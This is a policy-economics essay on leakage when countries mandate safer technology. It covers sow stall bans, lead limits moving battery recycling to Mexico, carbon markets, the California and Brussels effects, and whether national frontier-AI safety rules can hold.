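# Leakage and trade measures when countries mandate safer technology, from CFCs to frontier AI

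## What leakage is, and the argument that national safety rules cannot hold

When one country requires its industry to use a safer technology and other countries do not, the forbidden practice may shrink at home but grow abroad. Economists call this leakage. British pig farming is a small example. In 1999 the United Kingdom banned tethers and sow stalls, enclosures so narrow that a pregnant pig cannot turn around. The European Union's ban on stalls took effect only in 2013, and it still allows them for the first four weeks after mating. In a more recent debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Agricultural Sector*, an MP said that 95% of British pork imports came from countries where sow stalls remained legal.

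British pig meat production fell after the ban and imports rose. According to the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *The English pig industry* (2009), UK production dropped from 1.155 million tonnes in 1998 to 0.739 million in 2007, and the country went from producing 84% of the pig meat it ate to importing more than half, mainly from Denmark, the Netherlands and Germany. The British Pig Executive, an industry body, estimated that 66% of the imported meat came from pigs reared in ways that British law forbade. The supermarkets' trade association put the share closer to half.

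It is hard to say how much of this the ban caused. Pig prices had slumped worldwide in 1998, swine fever and foot-and-mouth disease struck in 2000 and 2001, and feed costs rose sharply in 2007. The herd shrank by 38% in the five years to June 2003, which included the ban and both epidemics, according to official figures in Hansard (2003), the record of Parliament. Witnesses before the committee disagreed even on the ban's running cost. The Pig Executive put it at 6.4p per kilogram of meat, the campaign group Compassion in World Farming put it at 2p, and the animal charity RSPCA said there was none. The committee still concluded that moving years ahead of most of the EU had been "a significant factor in driving many farms out of business".

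In July 1998, before the ban began, the MP David Davis asked the agriculture ministry to require that all pork and bacon sold in Britain meet British welfare rules, wherever the pig had lived (Hansard, 1998). The minister replied that EU single market rules did not allow it. On the government's reading of the law, Britain could regulate how its own farmers kept pigs but could not require all the pork in its shops to meet the same standards.

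### The leakage rate

The stall ban was a technology-forcing rule in the wider sense of the term, which includes standards that an industry could already meet but chooses not to. Farmers knew how to house sows in groups, but many used stalls because stalls were cheaper to run. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) uses the term more narrowly, for a standard that existing technology cannot meet. Its two cases come from the American car industry. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set emissions limits for new cars from 1975, and the regulator succeeded in forcing carmakers to adopt the catalytic converter. A 1969 airbag mandate went badly, and airbags did not become compulsory for nearly twenty years.

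Leakage is the increase in the harmful activity outside the regulating countries that their rule causes. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations' panel on climate science, expresses it for carbon dioxide as a ratio, which works for other harms too:

leakage rate = increase outside the regulating countries ÷ reduction inside them

If a rule cuts a pollutant by 100 tonnes at home but adds 30 tonnes abroad, the leakage rate is 30% and the net global cut is 70 tonnes. At a rate of 100%, the rule only moves the harm. Above 100%, it increases the total harm, which can happen if the foreign producers who step in pollute more per unit. The IPCC judged rates that high unlikely for carbon, because transport costs, local market conditions and product differences all favour making things near the customer. Observed rates have been well below that level, averaging 25% and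 13% in the two studies that IISD's *Addressing Carbon Leakage* cites.

Leakage is hard to measure because the definition counts only the increase that the rule causes, and some of the lost British pig production would have gone abroad anyway. The government also holds no data on how producers abroad reared the pork that Britain imports, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Pigs* (2025). The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but nobody can put a reliable percentage on it.

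### Relocation, displacement and some neighbouring problems

Leakage can happen through relocation, when a regulated firm moves its activity to a country without the rule, or through displacement, when the firm stays and unregulated foreign rivals take over its market share or technical lead. The pig case was mostly displacement, as British farmers sold up or cut back and Danish farmers sold more bacon. The two call for different remedies. A government might keep a firm from relocating by offering subsidies or making it expensive to leave, but neither step affects a competitor that was never in the country.

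Free riding, which means benefiting from other countries' efforts without contributing, is a separate problem from leakage, though the two often occur together. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, an economist's account of why environmental treaties succeed or fail, draws the distinction. A country that goes on polluting as before while its neighbours cut back is free riding, but it isn't causing leakage. Free riding can survive even a treaty that every country joins, if each promises too little. Leakage happens when output and use of a harmful product move to countries outside the agreement as other countries reduce theirs. This worsens free riding, since it undoes part of what any country achieves by acting alone. Barrett adds that worry about leakage can also help a treaty by giving members a reason of their own to carry out threatened trade sanctions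 against outsiders, as in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

Smuggling, unlike leakage, is illegal. The Danish bacon in British shops was legal to import and sell. By contrast, the port health authority at Dover reported seizing 14.2 tonnes of contraband meat, a figure that an opposition spokesman raised in a debate in Westminster Brief. Better border checks can reduce smuggling, but they do not affect lawful imports.

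In a race to the bottom, governments weaken their own standards to attract or keep business. Leakage, by contrast, can occur without any government changing its laws. It may start such a race if a country that is losing an industry repeals the rule it blames. Fear of leakage may also be enough to stop a government from adopting the rule at all.

### Where a rule can attach

The amount of leakage depends partly on what the law regulates. A production rule, such as the stall ban, governs how firms make something inside the country. It allows both forms of leakage, because a firm can escape it by moving and a foreign rival never has to comply. It can also put home producers at a disadvantage in their own market, where they compete with imports made the cheaper way.

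A sale rule, which is what Davis asked for, governs what anyone may sell or supply in the country, wherever it was made. Under such a rule, a firm gains no advantage in its home market by relocating, and foreign rivals have to meet the standard or give up those customers. Some British supermarkets did this privately, by contract, requiring Danish farmers to meet British welfare standards for the pigs they sent to Britain. The Pig Executive put the extra cost at 5p to 6p per kilogram. But the same farmers could still use stalls for pork bound for other markets. A sale rule therefore does not prevent displacement in the rest of the world, and it does not cover what a producer makes only for its own use.

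An input rule governs who may obtain something that production needs, such as a chemical or a specialised computer chip. If the regulating countries control most of the supply, the rule can constrain producers even in countries that have no safety rule of their own. Firms then gain little by relocating, since they cannot produce in a country cut off from the input. The remaining risk is that rivals displace regulated firms by stockpiling the input, finding a substitute or learning to make it themselves.

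### The case of frontier AI

Artificial intelligence raises the same problem. Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable yet built, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, with Chinese companies close behind. Building such a model takes a lot of compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for AI safety law, suggested a possible legal threshold of 10^26 computing operations, which it estimated would cost around $100 million or more. A safety mandate of this kind might require developers to assess a model's risks and test it for dangerous abilities, or to get a licence before releasing or even training it.

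Internal deployment and open-weight models both matter for leakage. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not the model is later released. This use is already extensive. Quartz (2026) reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude accounted for more than 80% of code contributions to the company's own codebase. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that fix how it behaves) anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall the copies, and other people can train them further. *Frontier AI Regulation* noted that further training could take a model from below a legal threshold to above it.

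### The sceptical argument

Many politicians, companies and commentators doubt that one country, or a few, can make AI safer by law if others don't do the same. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, collects examples of this view to rebut it. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China. Qi (2026) reported the remark, citing Reuters, in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article for the Chinese state-run *Global Times*.

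People who want more regulation share some of the worry. The AI critic Gary Marcus has urged the US Senate to create an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed a bill to outlaw superhuman AI, partly because, he argued, a permanent ban by the United States alone would guarantee that the country fell behind. Anthropic has called for leading laboratories to coordinate a slowdown. According to Fudan University, Anthropic wrote in its report on the subject that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less.

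Put as an argument about leakage, the sceptics' case has four premises:

1. Frontier development can move to another country, or foreign rivals can replace it.
2. A safety mandate costs enough to cause this.
3. AI made without the mandate can still reach or harm the country that imposed it.
4. The mandating countries cannot prevent this through market access or trade measures.

Therefore national mandates do not lower the overall risk.

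Premise 1 covers both relocation and displacement. A developer's most valuable assets are its staff and its trained models, and a model is a file that the company can copy to a data centre in another country. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which favours regulation, lists "regulatory flight" among its unsolved problems and says that a regime that drove companies to laxer jurisdictions could be counterproductive. As for displacement, Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems narrowed from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Abiri infers that no lead lasts long enough to justify giving up safety for it. A sceptic can take the same figures as a sign that Chinese systems are ready to replace American ones if American developers have to slow down.

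The burden in premise 2 is mostly delay. If the leader is only months ahead, it could lose the lead to a testing requirement that delays each model by some months, even if the tests are cheap. Governments may also misjudge how much a rule will cost. When British ministers agreed to the stall ban in 1991, officials put its cost to the industry at about £9 million; the magazine *Pig World* later put it at £323 million.

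On premise 3, the sceptic has a stronger case for AI than for pig farming, because the harms that people fear from AI cross borders. A stall in Denmark harms a Danish sow, and Britain's own sows are better off whatever Danish farmers do. But criminals can use a foreign AI model to break into British computers, and anyone in Britain can download an open-weight model from abroad. Abiri rejects the sceptics' conclusion but expects frontier models to be able to guide even modestly funded groups through making a biological weapon. A disease released in a country without safety rules could spread to one that has them.

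Premise 4 answers an objection that *Frontier AI Regulation* raises, which is that a country can write its law as a sale rule. People are unlikely to emigrate to get a different chatbot, and companies want their business, so rules on which models people in a country can use should bind developers everywhere. The sceptic replies that the most dangerous uses may involve no sale. A sale rule does not reach a foreign company that deploys a model internally or a foreign army that builds one for itself, and it has little effect on someone who releases a model's weights online for free. A rival with a large home market can also do without the regulated one. On this view, chip restrictions might slow that rival, but only until it makes its own chips.

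The premises establish only that some leakage occurs, which is not enough to support the conclusion. With leakage of 30%, a mandate would still remove 70% of the harm. To conclude that mandates do not lower the overall risk, the sceptic has to hold either that nearly all the dangerous activity would reappear abroad or that whatever did reappear would be enough to do most of the damage. The second claim is more natural for AI than for a pollutant, whose harm is roughly proportional to the amount emitted. One uncontrolled AI system, or one engineered epidemic, might be a catastrophe however many other developers had behaved well.

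*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, warns that overly strict and broad rules in the UK, which has a modest share of the industry, might deny its citizens the benefits of AI without much reducing the risk worldwide. It still supports regulation written specifically for frontier systems. For the country in the lead, the argument can go further. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to stay well ahead, in part because a healthy lead would leave time for safety work at the critical stage. If he is right, a mandate that passed the lead to a less careful rival would raise the total risk, the equivalent of leakage above 100%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that this argument assumes the US government would treat safety as an important goal and so would use its lead for safety work.

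## How far production has moved abroad under past rules

The sceptics' argument holds only if leakage is large, and most of the evidence on its size comes from pollution rules. In 2020 the World Bank wrote in its *World Development Report* that strict environmental regulation had not led to large relocations of polluting industries. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2022) describes a counterexample, in which an American limit on airborne lead shifted battery recycling to Mexico, along with some of its effects on health.

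### Battery recycling

Recyclers recover the lead from almost every used car battery in the United States, and most of it goes into new batteries. The process gives off lead dust, which is especially dangerous to fetuses and young children. In January 2009 the US cut the permitted concentration of lead in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico kept its limit at 1.5. American plants could comply by filtering their exhaust and enclosing their work areas, but this was expensive, especially for old plants. Companies could also legally ship the batteries abroad, which Rosenthal (2011) called "exporting the work and the danger" in *Lead From Old U.S. Batteries Sent to Mexico Raises Risks*, a report for the *New York Times*.

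Tanaka and colleagues estimated the rule's domestic effect by comparing readings from air monitors within two miles of lead-emitting plants. Lead concentrations fell by 44% in places that had been above the new limit, mostly around battery recyclers, relative to places that already complied. Cleaner equipment probably explains part of the fall, but the United States also recycled less lead. Its output of lead from old batteries dropped by 13% between 2007 and 2014, and only ten of the 15 recycling plants open in 2007 were still running at the end of 2014.

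Exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly flat from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014. Value added at Mexican battery recyclers (the value of their output minus what they paid for materials and services) grew by 243% between 2008 and 2013, after growing by 62% in the previous five years. In other Mexican metal industries, it shrank by 2% on average over the later period.

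Nobody systematically measured airborne lead outside Mexico City, so the researchers studied birth weight instead. They compared mothers living within two miles of a recycling plant with mothers who lived two to four miles away and gave birth in the same hospital in the same year. After 2009, the share of babies weighing under 2.5 kilograms rose by 2.0 percentage points in the nearer group relative to the farther group, from a starting level of 9.5%. The entire effect came from Ministry of Health hospitals, which mainly serve poorer families and where the share rose by 4.8 points from 12.8%.

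The birth data are persuasive because the gap between the two groups showed no upward trend before 2009 and widened that year. The evidence about what happened inside the Mexican plants is weaker, since the census covers their output only every five years. Without measurements of Mexican air, Tanaka and colleagues could not calculate a leakage rate. They also do not establish how much American babies gained from the cleaner air, so it isn't clear whether total harm rose or fell.

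This shift was unusually easy to trace, partly because few countries could take the batteries. The Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste, in principle bars its members from trading such waste with countries that have not ratified it, unless they have a separate agreement. The United States has not ratified it and had agreements only with Canada and Mexico. If the batteries had gone to thirty countries, the researchers might not have detected the shift.

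### Multinational companies

A company that already has factories in several countries should find it easiest to escape a national rule. Hanna (2006), in *U.S. Environmental Regulation and FDI*, tested this on 2,235 American multinationals, using confidential government surveys of their foreign operations between 1966 and 1999. Under the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, the federal regulator decides each year which counties fail national air standards, and polluting plants in those counties face much tougher requirements than identical plants elsewhere. Hanna examined whether a company expanded abroad in an industry when more of its American plants in that industry came under the tougher rules, controlling for trends that affected the whole industry or the whole company.

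The average level of regulation raised a multinational's foreign assets in a polluting industry by 5.3% and its foreign output by 9%. The foreign base was fairly small, so the increase in assets equalled only about 0.6% of the multinationals' domestic assets in polluting industries. The companies did not favour poor countries with weak environmental laws. Regulation also did not make them more likely to start a new foreign investment or enter more countries, which suggests that they mostly made more use of plants they already had.

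Hanna regards the estimate as a lower bound on the effect of a uniform national rule, because companies could also avoid the existing regulation by shifting work to a cleaner American county. But the sample left out firms that never produced abroad, which presumably had less scope to move.

European carbon pricing produced even less movement. Since 2005, the EU's emissions trading system has required power stations and large factories to have a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The total number of permits is capped, and companies can trade them. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014, including 261 that owned plants covered by the system. If these 261 companies were moving their emissions out of Europe, the European share of their total should have fallen relative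 to the other companies' share. The study found no evidence of leakage, even among companies in energy-intensive industries, and could rule out a rate above 14%. The covered companies also reduced their emissions outside Europe.

Both studies track shifts within companies, so they measure relocation but not the loss of business to foreign competitors. If a European steelmaker closed and an unrelated Turkish one took its customers, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues would not count the Turkish company's emissions. Hanna makes the same point about American firms that shut down because they could not compete with imports.

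### Estimates from trade and investment

Trade data can show some of that displacement. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) estimated leakage rates for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median was about 3%, but the mean was 14% because a few combinations of country and sector had much higher rates. Rates were especially high in small open economies and in basic metals. Another OECD study, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, examined cement and steel, two of the industries where governments worry most about leakage. Its rough estimate was that leakage through trade cancelled about 13% of the emissions cut achieved by carbon prices.

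*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies of carbon markets around the world. Simulation models that predict a policy's effects gave leakage rates from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. (A negative rate means that emissions fall abroad too.) Pooled results from studies of what happened in practice showed no statistically significant effect on trade in goods or on emissions within companies, but they did show a significant effect on where companies invest. Each pooled result rests on only three or four studies, and the investment result can't be converted into a leakage rate because it counts foreign subsidiaries and spending, not emissions.

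The models also include a kind of leakage that most safety rules do not cause. Böhringer and Rosendahl (2026), in *Understanding Carbon Leakage*, distinguish leakage through lost competitiveness from leakage through the fuel market. When some countries burn less coal, oil or gas, the world price falls and other countries burn more. A ban on sow stalls has no such effect, so modelled rates of carbon leakage may be a poor guide to leakage under other rules.

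The investment studies show more evidence of relocation than the trade figures do. In Italy, the EU system slightly increased the number of new foreign subsidiaries and had a larger effect on production in them. In Germany, it encouraged investment abroad, mainly by a small group of firms with little fixed capital. Within a few years of the launch of China's pilot carbon markets, Chinese companies moved investment out of the pilot regions, although permits cost only about $5 a tonne. The investment went both to foreign countries and to other parts of China, where moving is presumably easier.

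### Why some industries move and others stay

A company deciding whether to leave has to compare a yearly cost with a one-off cost. Suppose that compliance costs C a year, that producing abroad adds T a year in transport, and that moving costs M once. If the company wants a yearly return of r on its money, moving pays when

(C − T) ÷ r > M

Tanaka and colleagues cite an estimate that meeting the new lead limit would cost 14 American plants $9.6 million a year, or about $690,000 each. If sending batteries and lead the extra distance cost $290,000 a year, moving one plant's work abroad would save $400,000 a year. A company that wants a 10% return would pay up to $4 million upfront for that saving. A new smelter would normally cost far more, so the company would stay and comply. But if it already had a half-empty smelter in Mexico, the upfront cost of moving would be close to zero, and any saving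 would be enough. Johnson Controls, a large American car-parts maker, had built a recycling plant in Mexico around 2004.

The same arithmetic helps to explain why investment can leak even when existing production stays where it is. When plants wear out, their owners have to build new ones somewhere, and M is then only the difference between the cost of building abroad and at home. A study that covers a few years of output may therefore miss a gradual loss of new factories.

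How much C matters depends on the value of the product. By the estimate Hanna uses, environmental compliance made up about 2% of American manufacturers' production costs, which was roughly 12% of a multinational's profits. The lead rule appears to have cost even less on average. Its cost of $9.6 million a year, spread over the 1.1 million tonnes of lead that American recyclers produced in 2007, comes to about $9 a tonne, for a metal that sold for well over $1,000 a tonne. A cost that small should have driven little production abroad. Perhaps it fell very unevenly, with modern plants needing little work and old ones needing to be rebuilt. A second federal standard, on the smelters' own emissions, may have added to the pressure before its 2014 deadline.

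Industries are harder to move abroad when their goods are expensive to transport or their plants are hard to relocate. Old batteries and lead are easy to ship, whereas cement is heavy and cheap, and a steelworks cannot be moved. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that industries with high pollution-control costs tend to be the least mobile. If so, an average over all industries will show little leakage, because the firms with the strongest reason to leave find it hardest. Battery recycling may be an unusual industry that has high pollution-control costs but could move easily.

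A plant also benefits from having trained workers, suppliers and customers nearby, and it loses some of this if it moves alone. Such clusters can make the effect of rules harder to measure. One early study concluded that strict air rules did not deter companies from building car factories in an American county. Hanna objects that many counties with strict rules had dirty air because manufacturers had long found them good places to operate, so their appeal could have hidden the rules' effect.

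Governments have also protected the industries most likely to leave. During the first three phases of the EU system, vulnerable industries received generous numbers of free permits. Germany's environment agency attributes the limited evidence of leakage to low carbon prices, protective measures like these and the difficulty of moving plants (Umweltbundesamt, 2026). The European results therefore reflect the rule combined with its safeguards, and are weaker evidence of what the rule would have done alone. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, carbon charges at the border or subsidies tied to output lowered the leakage rate by about nine percentage points.

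The EU carbon market exempts installations below certain sizes, and Chen and colleagues describe research in which such thresholds push production towards smaller and dirtier firms in the same country. Industries also have a reason to overstate the risk of leakage. In a survey of about 800 manufacturers in six EU countries, firms under the carbon market were more likely than others to say that future carbon prices would make them consider cutting back in Europe. Firms lose nothing by giving such answers and may win free permits. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* warns that vague claims about leakage can be used to justify many policies, some of them protectionist.

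Rivals abroad matter most when they can expand quickly. Danish pig farmers already had herds, slaughterhouses and British customers when Britain banned stalls, and Mexico had at least eleven battery recyclers before the American rule changed. One model in the review by Chen and colleagues predicted that if the EU cut emissions alone, leakage through lost competitiveness would be 28%. If China joined in, leakage would fall to 3%, since China has the factories that would otherwise take over the work.

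### The Porter hypothesis

Some economists think that a strict rule can make domestic firms more competitive. Michael Porter of Harvard Business School and Claas van der Linde made the best-known case for this idea, now called the Porter hypothesis, in 1995. They argued that pollution is often a sign of waste, and that a well-designed standard makes firms look for improvements they had overlooked. A firm that solves the problem early can also sell its solution when other countries adopt similar rules. The weak form of the hypothesis holds only that regulation causes innovation. The strong form matters more for leakage because it holds that the gains from innovation exceed the cost of the rule.

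Some of the European evidence is consistent with this. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues summarise research finding that French manufacturers in the carbon market cut their emissions by 8% to 12% compared with similar firms outside it, without any loss of jobs or value added. Their own study found that multinationals covered by the market also cut emissions outside Europe, which would make sense if they were using new, cleaner methods in all their plants. Firms under the carbon markets in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama also cut emissions at sites that the rules did not cover.

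This is better evidence for the weak form than for the strong one. A firm can lose nothing without becoming more competitive, and many of these firms received their permits for free. A multinational may also emit less abroad because it is producing less there, since a rule that raises its costs and prices can reduce its sales everywhere.

The American evidence mostly goes against the strong form. Research that Hanna cites found that the Clean Air Act slowed the growth of polluting manufacturers in counties with tougher rules, and the multinationals Hanna studied responded by producing more abroad. In battery recycling, a third of the plants open in 2007 had closed by the end of 2014. Yet in June 2009, five months after the lead limit took effect, Johnson Controls announced a new American recycling plant, the first in the country in twenty years. A strict rule can evidently drive out old plants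 without deterring companies from building new ones.

Which effect is larger may depend on how strict the rule is. In a theoretical model by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, a low carbon price causes a little leakage, because developing cleaner technology isn't yet worth the expense. A higher price makes it worthwhile, and emissions abroad may then fall as the company spreads the technology to its other plants. If the price rises further, so much production leaves Europe that the company has less reason to invest in cleaner methods, and leakage returns. The model shows that this pattern is possible, but it doesn't estimate the prices at which an actual industry would reach each stage.

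### Small costs in mature industries

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues conclude only that modest differences in carbon prices do not cause leakage. Most of the other research is similarly limited to rules that added a few percent to costs in industries such as steel, cement and paper, whose basic methods are decades old. A more demanding rule could move more production abroad, as happened in battery recycling.

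The studies measure output, trade, investment or emissions. None measures whether a country lost its technical lead, which is the sceptics' worry about AI. A smelter that spends a year installing filters can go back to making the same metal for the same customers, but an AI developer delayed by a year might not regain its position.

The usual methods could miss even a large loss of this kind. Hanna compared more and less regulated firms within the same industry, which removed any effect shared by the whole industry. If regulation had made all American firms in an industry slower to innovate than their foreign rivals, the comparison would not have detected it.

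## The California effect and the Brussels effect

Most of the rules in those studies governed production, so a firm could avoid them by making its goods somewhere else. A rule on what can be sold can instead raise standards in places that never adopted it. In 2022 the European Union required phones and other small devices to charge through a USB-C port. Apple could have kept its Lightning port on iPhones sold elsewhere, but it switched later models to USB-C worldwide (Ito, Sallee and Smith, 2026, *Global Policy Spillovers*).

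The political scientist David Vogel named this kind of spread the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). He argued that freer trade had on balance strengthened environmental rules, partly because rich markets with strict standards, such as California and Germany, could set terms that outside producers had to meet. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a global version in *The Brussels Effect*, a 2012 article that she expanded into a book in 2020. She argued that the EU could regulate much of the world's commerce without treaties or the consent of other governments.

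In Vogel's account, the California effect worked through politics, because firms that had to meet a strict standard in one place had a reason to lobby for it in others. Many writers take the term to mean that carmakers built all their American cars to California's standard because making two versions would have cost more. Frankenreiter (2022) points out in *Cost-Based California Effects* that Vogel did not claim this.

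### How a strict standard spreads

A firm that sells in a market with strict rules first decides whether to stay. If the profit from those customers exceeds the cost of complying, it adapts its product. It then chooses whether to sell the adapted product everywhere or only where the law requires it.

Suppose that the strict version costs c more per unit, that the firm sells q units a year in places with weaker rules, and that keeping a separate version for those places costs F a year in design, tooling and record-keeping. Selling only the strict version is cheaper when

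F > c × q

Suppose a carmaker sells 500,000 cars a year in places with weak rules, and making a separate version for those places would cost $30 million a year. If the strict standard adds $40 to the cost of a car, meeting it everywhere costs an extra $20 million, so the company makes one version. If the standard adds $400, the extra cost is $200 million and the company makes two. Any premium that customers in those places will pay for the better car is subtracted from the added cost per car. Cheaper rules therefore spread more easily. A larger strict market also helps, because fewer of the company's sales are outside it.

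Once the firm has switched all its production, it may lobby the laxer country's government to impose the same standard on everyone, because rivals who sell only there would then have to bear the cost too. German carmakers, one of Vogel's examples, already fitted catalytic converters to the cars they sold in America, so they had less to lose from strict European standards than French and Italian makers of small cars did.

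Bradford calls it a de facto Brussels effect when companies choose to apply an EU rule worldwide, and a de jure effect when other governments write the rule into their own law. The de facto effect can occur without the de jure one, and a company can reverse it at any time.

Extraterritorial law differs from both effects because it gives firms a legal duty that reaches beyond the border. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, although both companies were American and the US authorities had cleared the deal. Two companies cannot merge in one market and stay separate in another, so the decision bound them everywhere. The EU also tried to make airlines buy carbon permits for the full length of any flight into or out of Europe. On a flight from San Francisco to London, only 9% of the emissions occur in EU airspace. Other governments protested, and the EU cut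 the scheme back to flights within Europe. Governments have less reason to protest when a company chooses to use one standard worldwide.

### Bradford's five conditions

*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version of the theory, sets out five conditions a jurisdiction's rule must meet to become a global standard.

| Condition | What happens without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A large market | Exporters give up the market and sell elsewhere | An EU rule on scrapped cars had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe |
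| Regulatory capacity: the expertise to write rules and the power to shut out violators | Firms can ignore the rule at little risk | Many Asian economies grew faster than their regulatory institutions |
| A preference for strict rules | Some other jurisdiction's stricter rule becomes the global one | The United States led on consumer and environmental rules until the 1980s, when the EU began to overtake it |
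| Targets that cannot move away | The regulated activity leaves | Traders could avoid an EU tax on financial transactions by dealing in other financial centres |
| Indivisible production | Firms obey the rule where it applies and keep their old practice elsewhere | Employers follow different minimum wage laws in different countries |

A jurisdiction that meets only the first four conditions can still enforce its rule on everyone who sells there. The fifth, that firms cannot divide their production between markets, determines whether anything changes for customers elsewhere. Bradford gives legal, technical and economic reasons why a firm may be unable to do so. The Honeywell merger was legally indivisible, but economic indivisibility is more common, as with the EU's chemicals law. The American company Dow announced that it would make all its chemicals to the EU standard, and the cosmetics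 firm Estée Lauder used a single safety standard for 95% of its production.

It can be harder than it looks to produce separate versions of a good for different markets. To grow genetically modified crops for buyers at home and conventional ones for Europe, American farmers would have to keep pollen from drifting between fields and use separate equipment, storage and shipping containers. Some decided to grow only varieties that the EU had approved.

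Bradford's theory does not specify how large F must be, or how often firms choose one version. Most of the evidence for it is examples like Dow's. The evidence on cars, eggs and websites is more systematic, and in all three cases at least some producers kept two standards.

### Car emissions

American federal law bars states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, but it makes an exception for California, which began regulating car pollution before the federal government did. California can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver, and the agency has granted more than 100, according to Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards*. Other states may adopt standards identical to California's but may not write their own, so carmakers never face more than two sets of rules. The court opinion in *California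 v. U.S. Env't Prot. Agency* quotes a legislator who was "firmly convinced" that the whole country would benefit from letting California keep setting more advanced standards.

Many states took up the option. California and 11 others together account for 29% of new vehicle sales in the United States, according to ARY News' *US automakers caught in crossfire of Trump, California EV battle*. By Vogel's account, Congress raised national standards to California's level in 1990 and again let the state set stricter ones.

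The de facto effect was weaker. For years carmakers built "California cars" and "49-state cars" with different emissions equipment, and Bradford lists car emissions among the cases where firms respond to different rules with different technologies. California's leadership may not have extended far beyond cars. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined each state's pollution control costs from 1977 to 1994 and found that California had at best a minor influence on other states.

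The best measurement of a de facto effect comes from fuel economy. In 2009 Japan began paying buyers roughly $700 to $1,500 towards a new car if the model beat a fuel-economy target for its weight. Among the models that Japanese companies sold in the United States, Ito and colleagues compared those also sold in Japan with those that were not. Before the subsidy, fuel economy in the two groups had followed parallel trends. Afterwards, the models also sold in Japan improved by 8.65% relative to the others, about a third of the 25.2% improvement that the subsidy caused in Japan.

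Most of the environmental benefit occurred in the United States because Americans drive much more. In the researchers' model of both markets, which allows for competing carmakers' reactions, the total cut in carbon dioxide was 4.04 times the cut in Japan. The carbon leakage formula gives a rate of about −300%, meaning that emissions fell by about three tonnes in the United States for each tonne they fell in Japan.

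The Japanese policy was a subsidy that carmakers could ignore, so a binding rule might have had a larger or smaller effect. The result also depended on which companies sold in Japan, since American firms sold too few cars there to have much reason to redesign them for the subsidy. The effect came mainly from models that a company built in one place and shipped to both countries, which suggests that it matters more whether the cars come from the same factory than whether they carry the same brand.

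The de jure effect has also crossed borders. By about 2013, 67 countries, 36 of them developing, had adopted car emission standards from richer countries, although no treaty required it. In *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (2012), Perkins and Neumayer tested whether trade helped explain such copying, using data on the car industry where earlier studies had used data on whole economies. They found that developing countries that exported more cars and parts to places with strict standards tended to have stricter standards themselves, as did those with more foreign investment in their car industries.

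This correlation fits Vogel's account, in which exporters have less reason to resist a rule they already comply with abroad. But a country with a growing car industry may also have more smog and richer citizens who want cleaner air, so it might have tightened its standards anyway.

### Eggs

California's egg laws began with the same gap as Britain's ban on sow stalls. In November 2008 voters passed Proposition 2, which required farms, from January 2015, to give hens enough room to turn around and spread their wings. It applied only to farms in California, so shops there could still sell eggs from hens caged in other states.

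In 2010 the state legislature extended the same standard to all fresh eggs sold in California, wherever the hens lived, starting on the same date. David Davis had asked the British government for this kind of rule in 1998. In 2018 another ballot measure, Proposition 12, required eggs sold in the state to come from cage-free hens starting in 2022 and set similar conditions for pork and veal.

California's egg industry shrank despite the sale rule. The agricultural economists Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk estimated in 2018 that by July 2016 the number of laying hens in the state and its egg production were both about 35% lower than they would have been without the new rules. When the rules began, egg prices in Californian cities were about 33% higher than they would otherwise have been, but the difference had fallen to about 9% by the last six months of the study.

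Out-of-state farmers now had to meet the same standard, but they kept their other advantages. Midwestern farms are close to the corn and soybeans that hens eat. Californian farmers also had to pay for new housing or keep fewer hens in their old barns, and some evidently decided the investment was not worthwhile.

Losing production was not in itself leakage, because the eggs that replaced California's had to come from hens with as much room, so Californians' demand did not go back to the small cages. But a company elsewhere that had some roomy barns could send the eggs from those barns to California and sell the rest in other states. To the extent that it had such barns already, the law would have changed where the eggs went without changing how any hen lived.

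Other states, including Massachusetts, Washington and Oregon, later passed their own rules on the eggs that shops could sell. By 2024 roughly 40% of American laying hens lived outside cages, up from a small share ten years earlier. But McDonald's and many other companies had also promised to buy only cage-free eggs, so it is hard to say how much of the change California caused.

### Data protection

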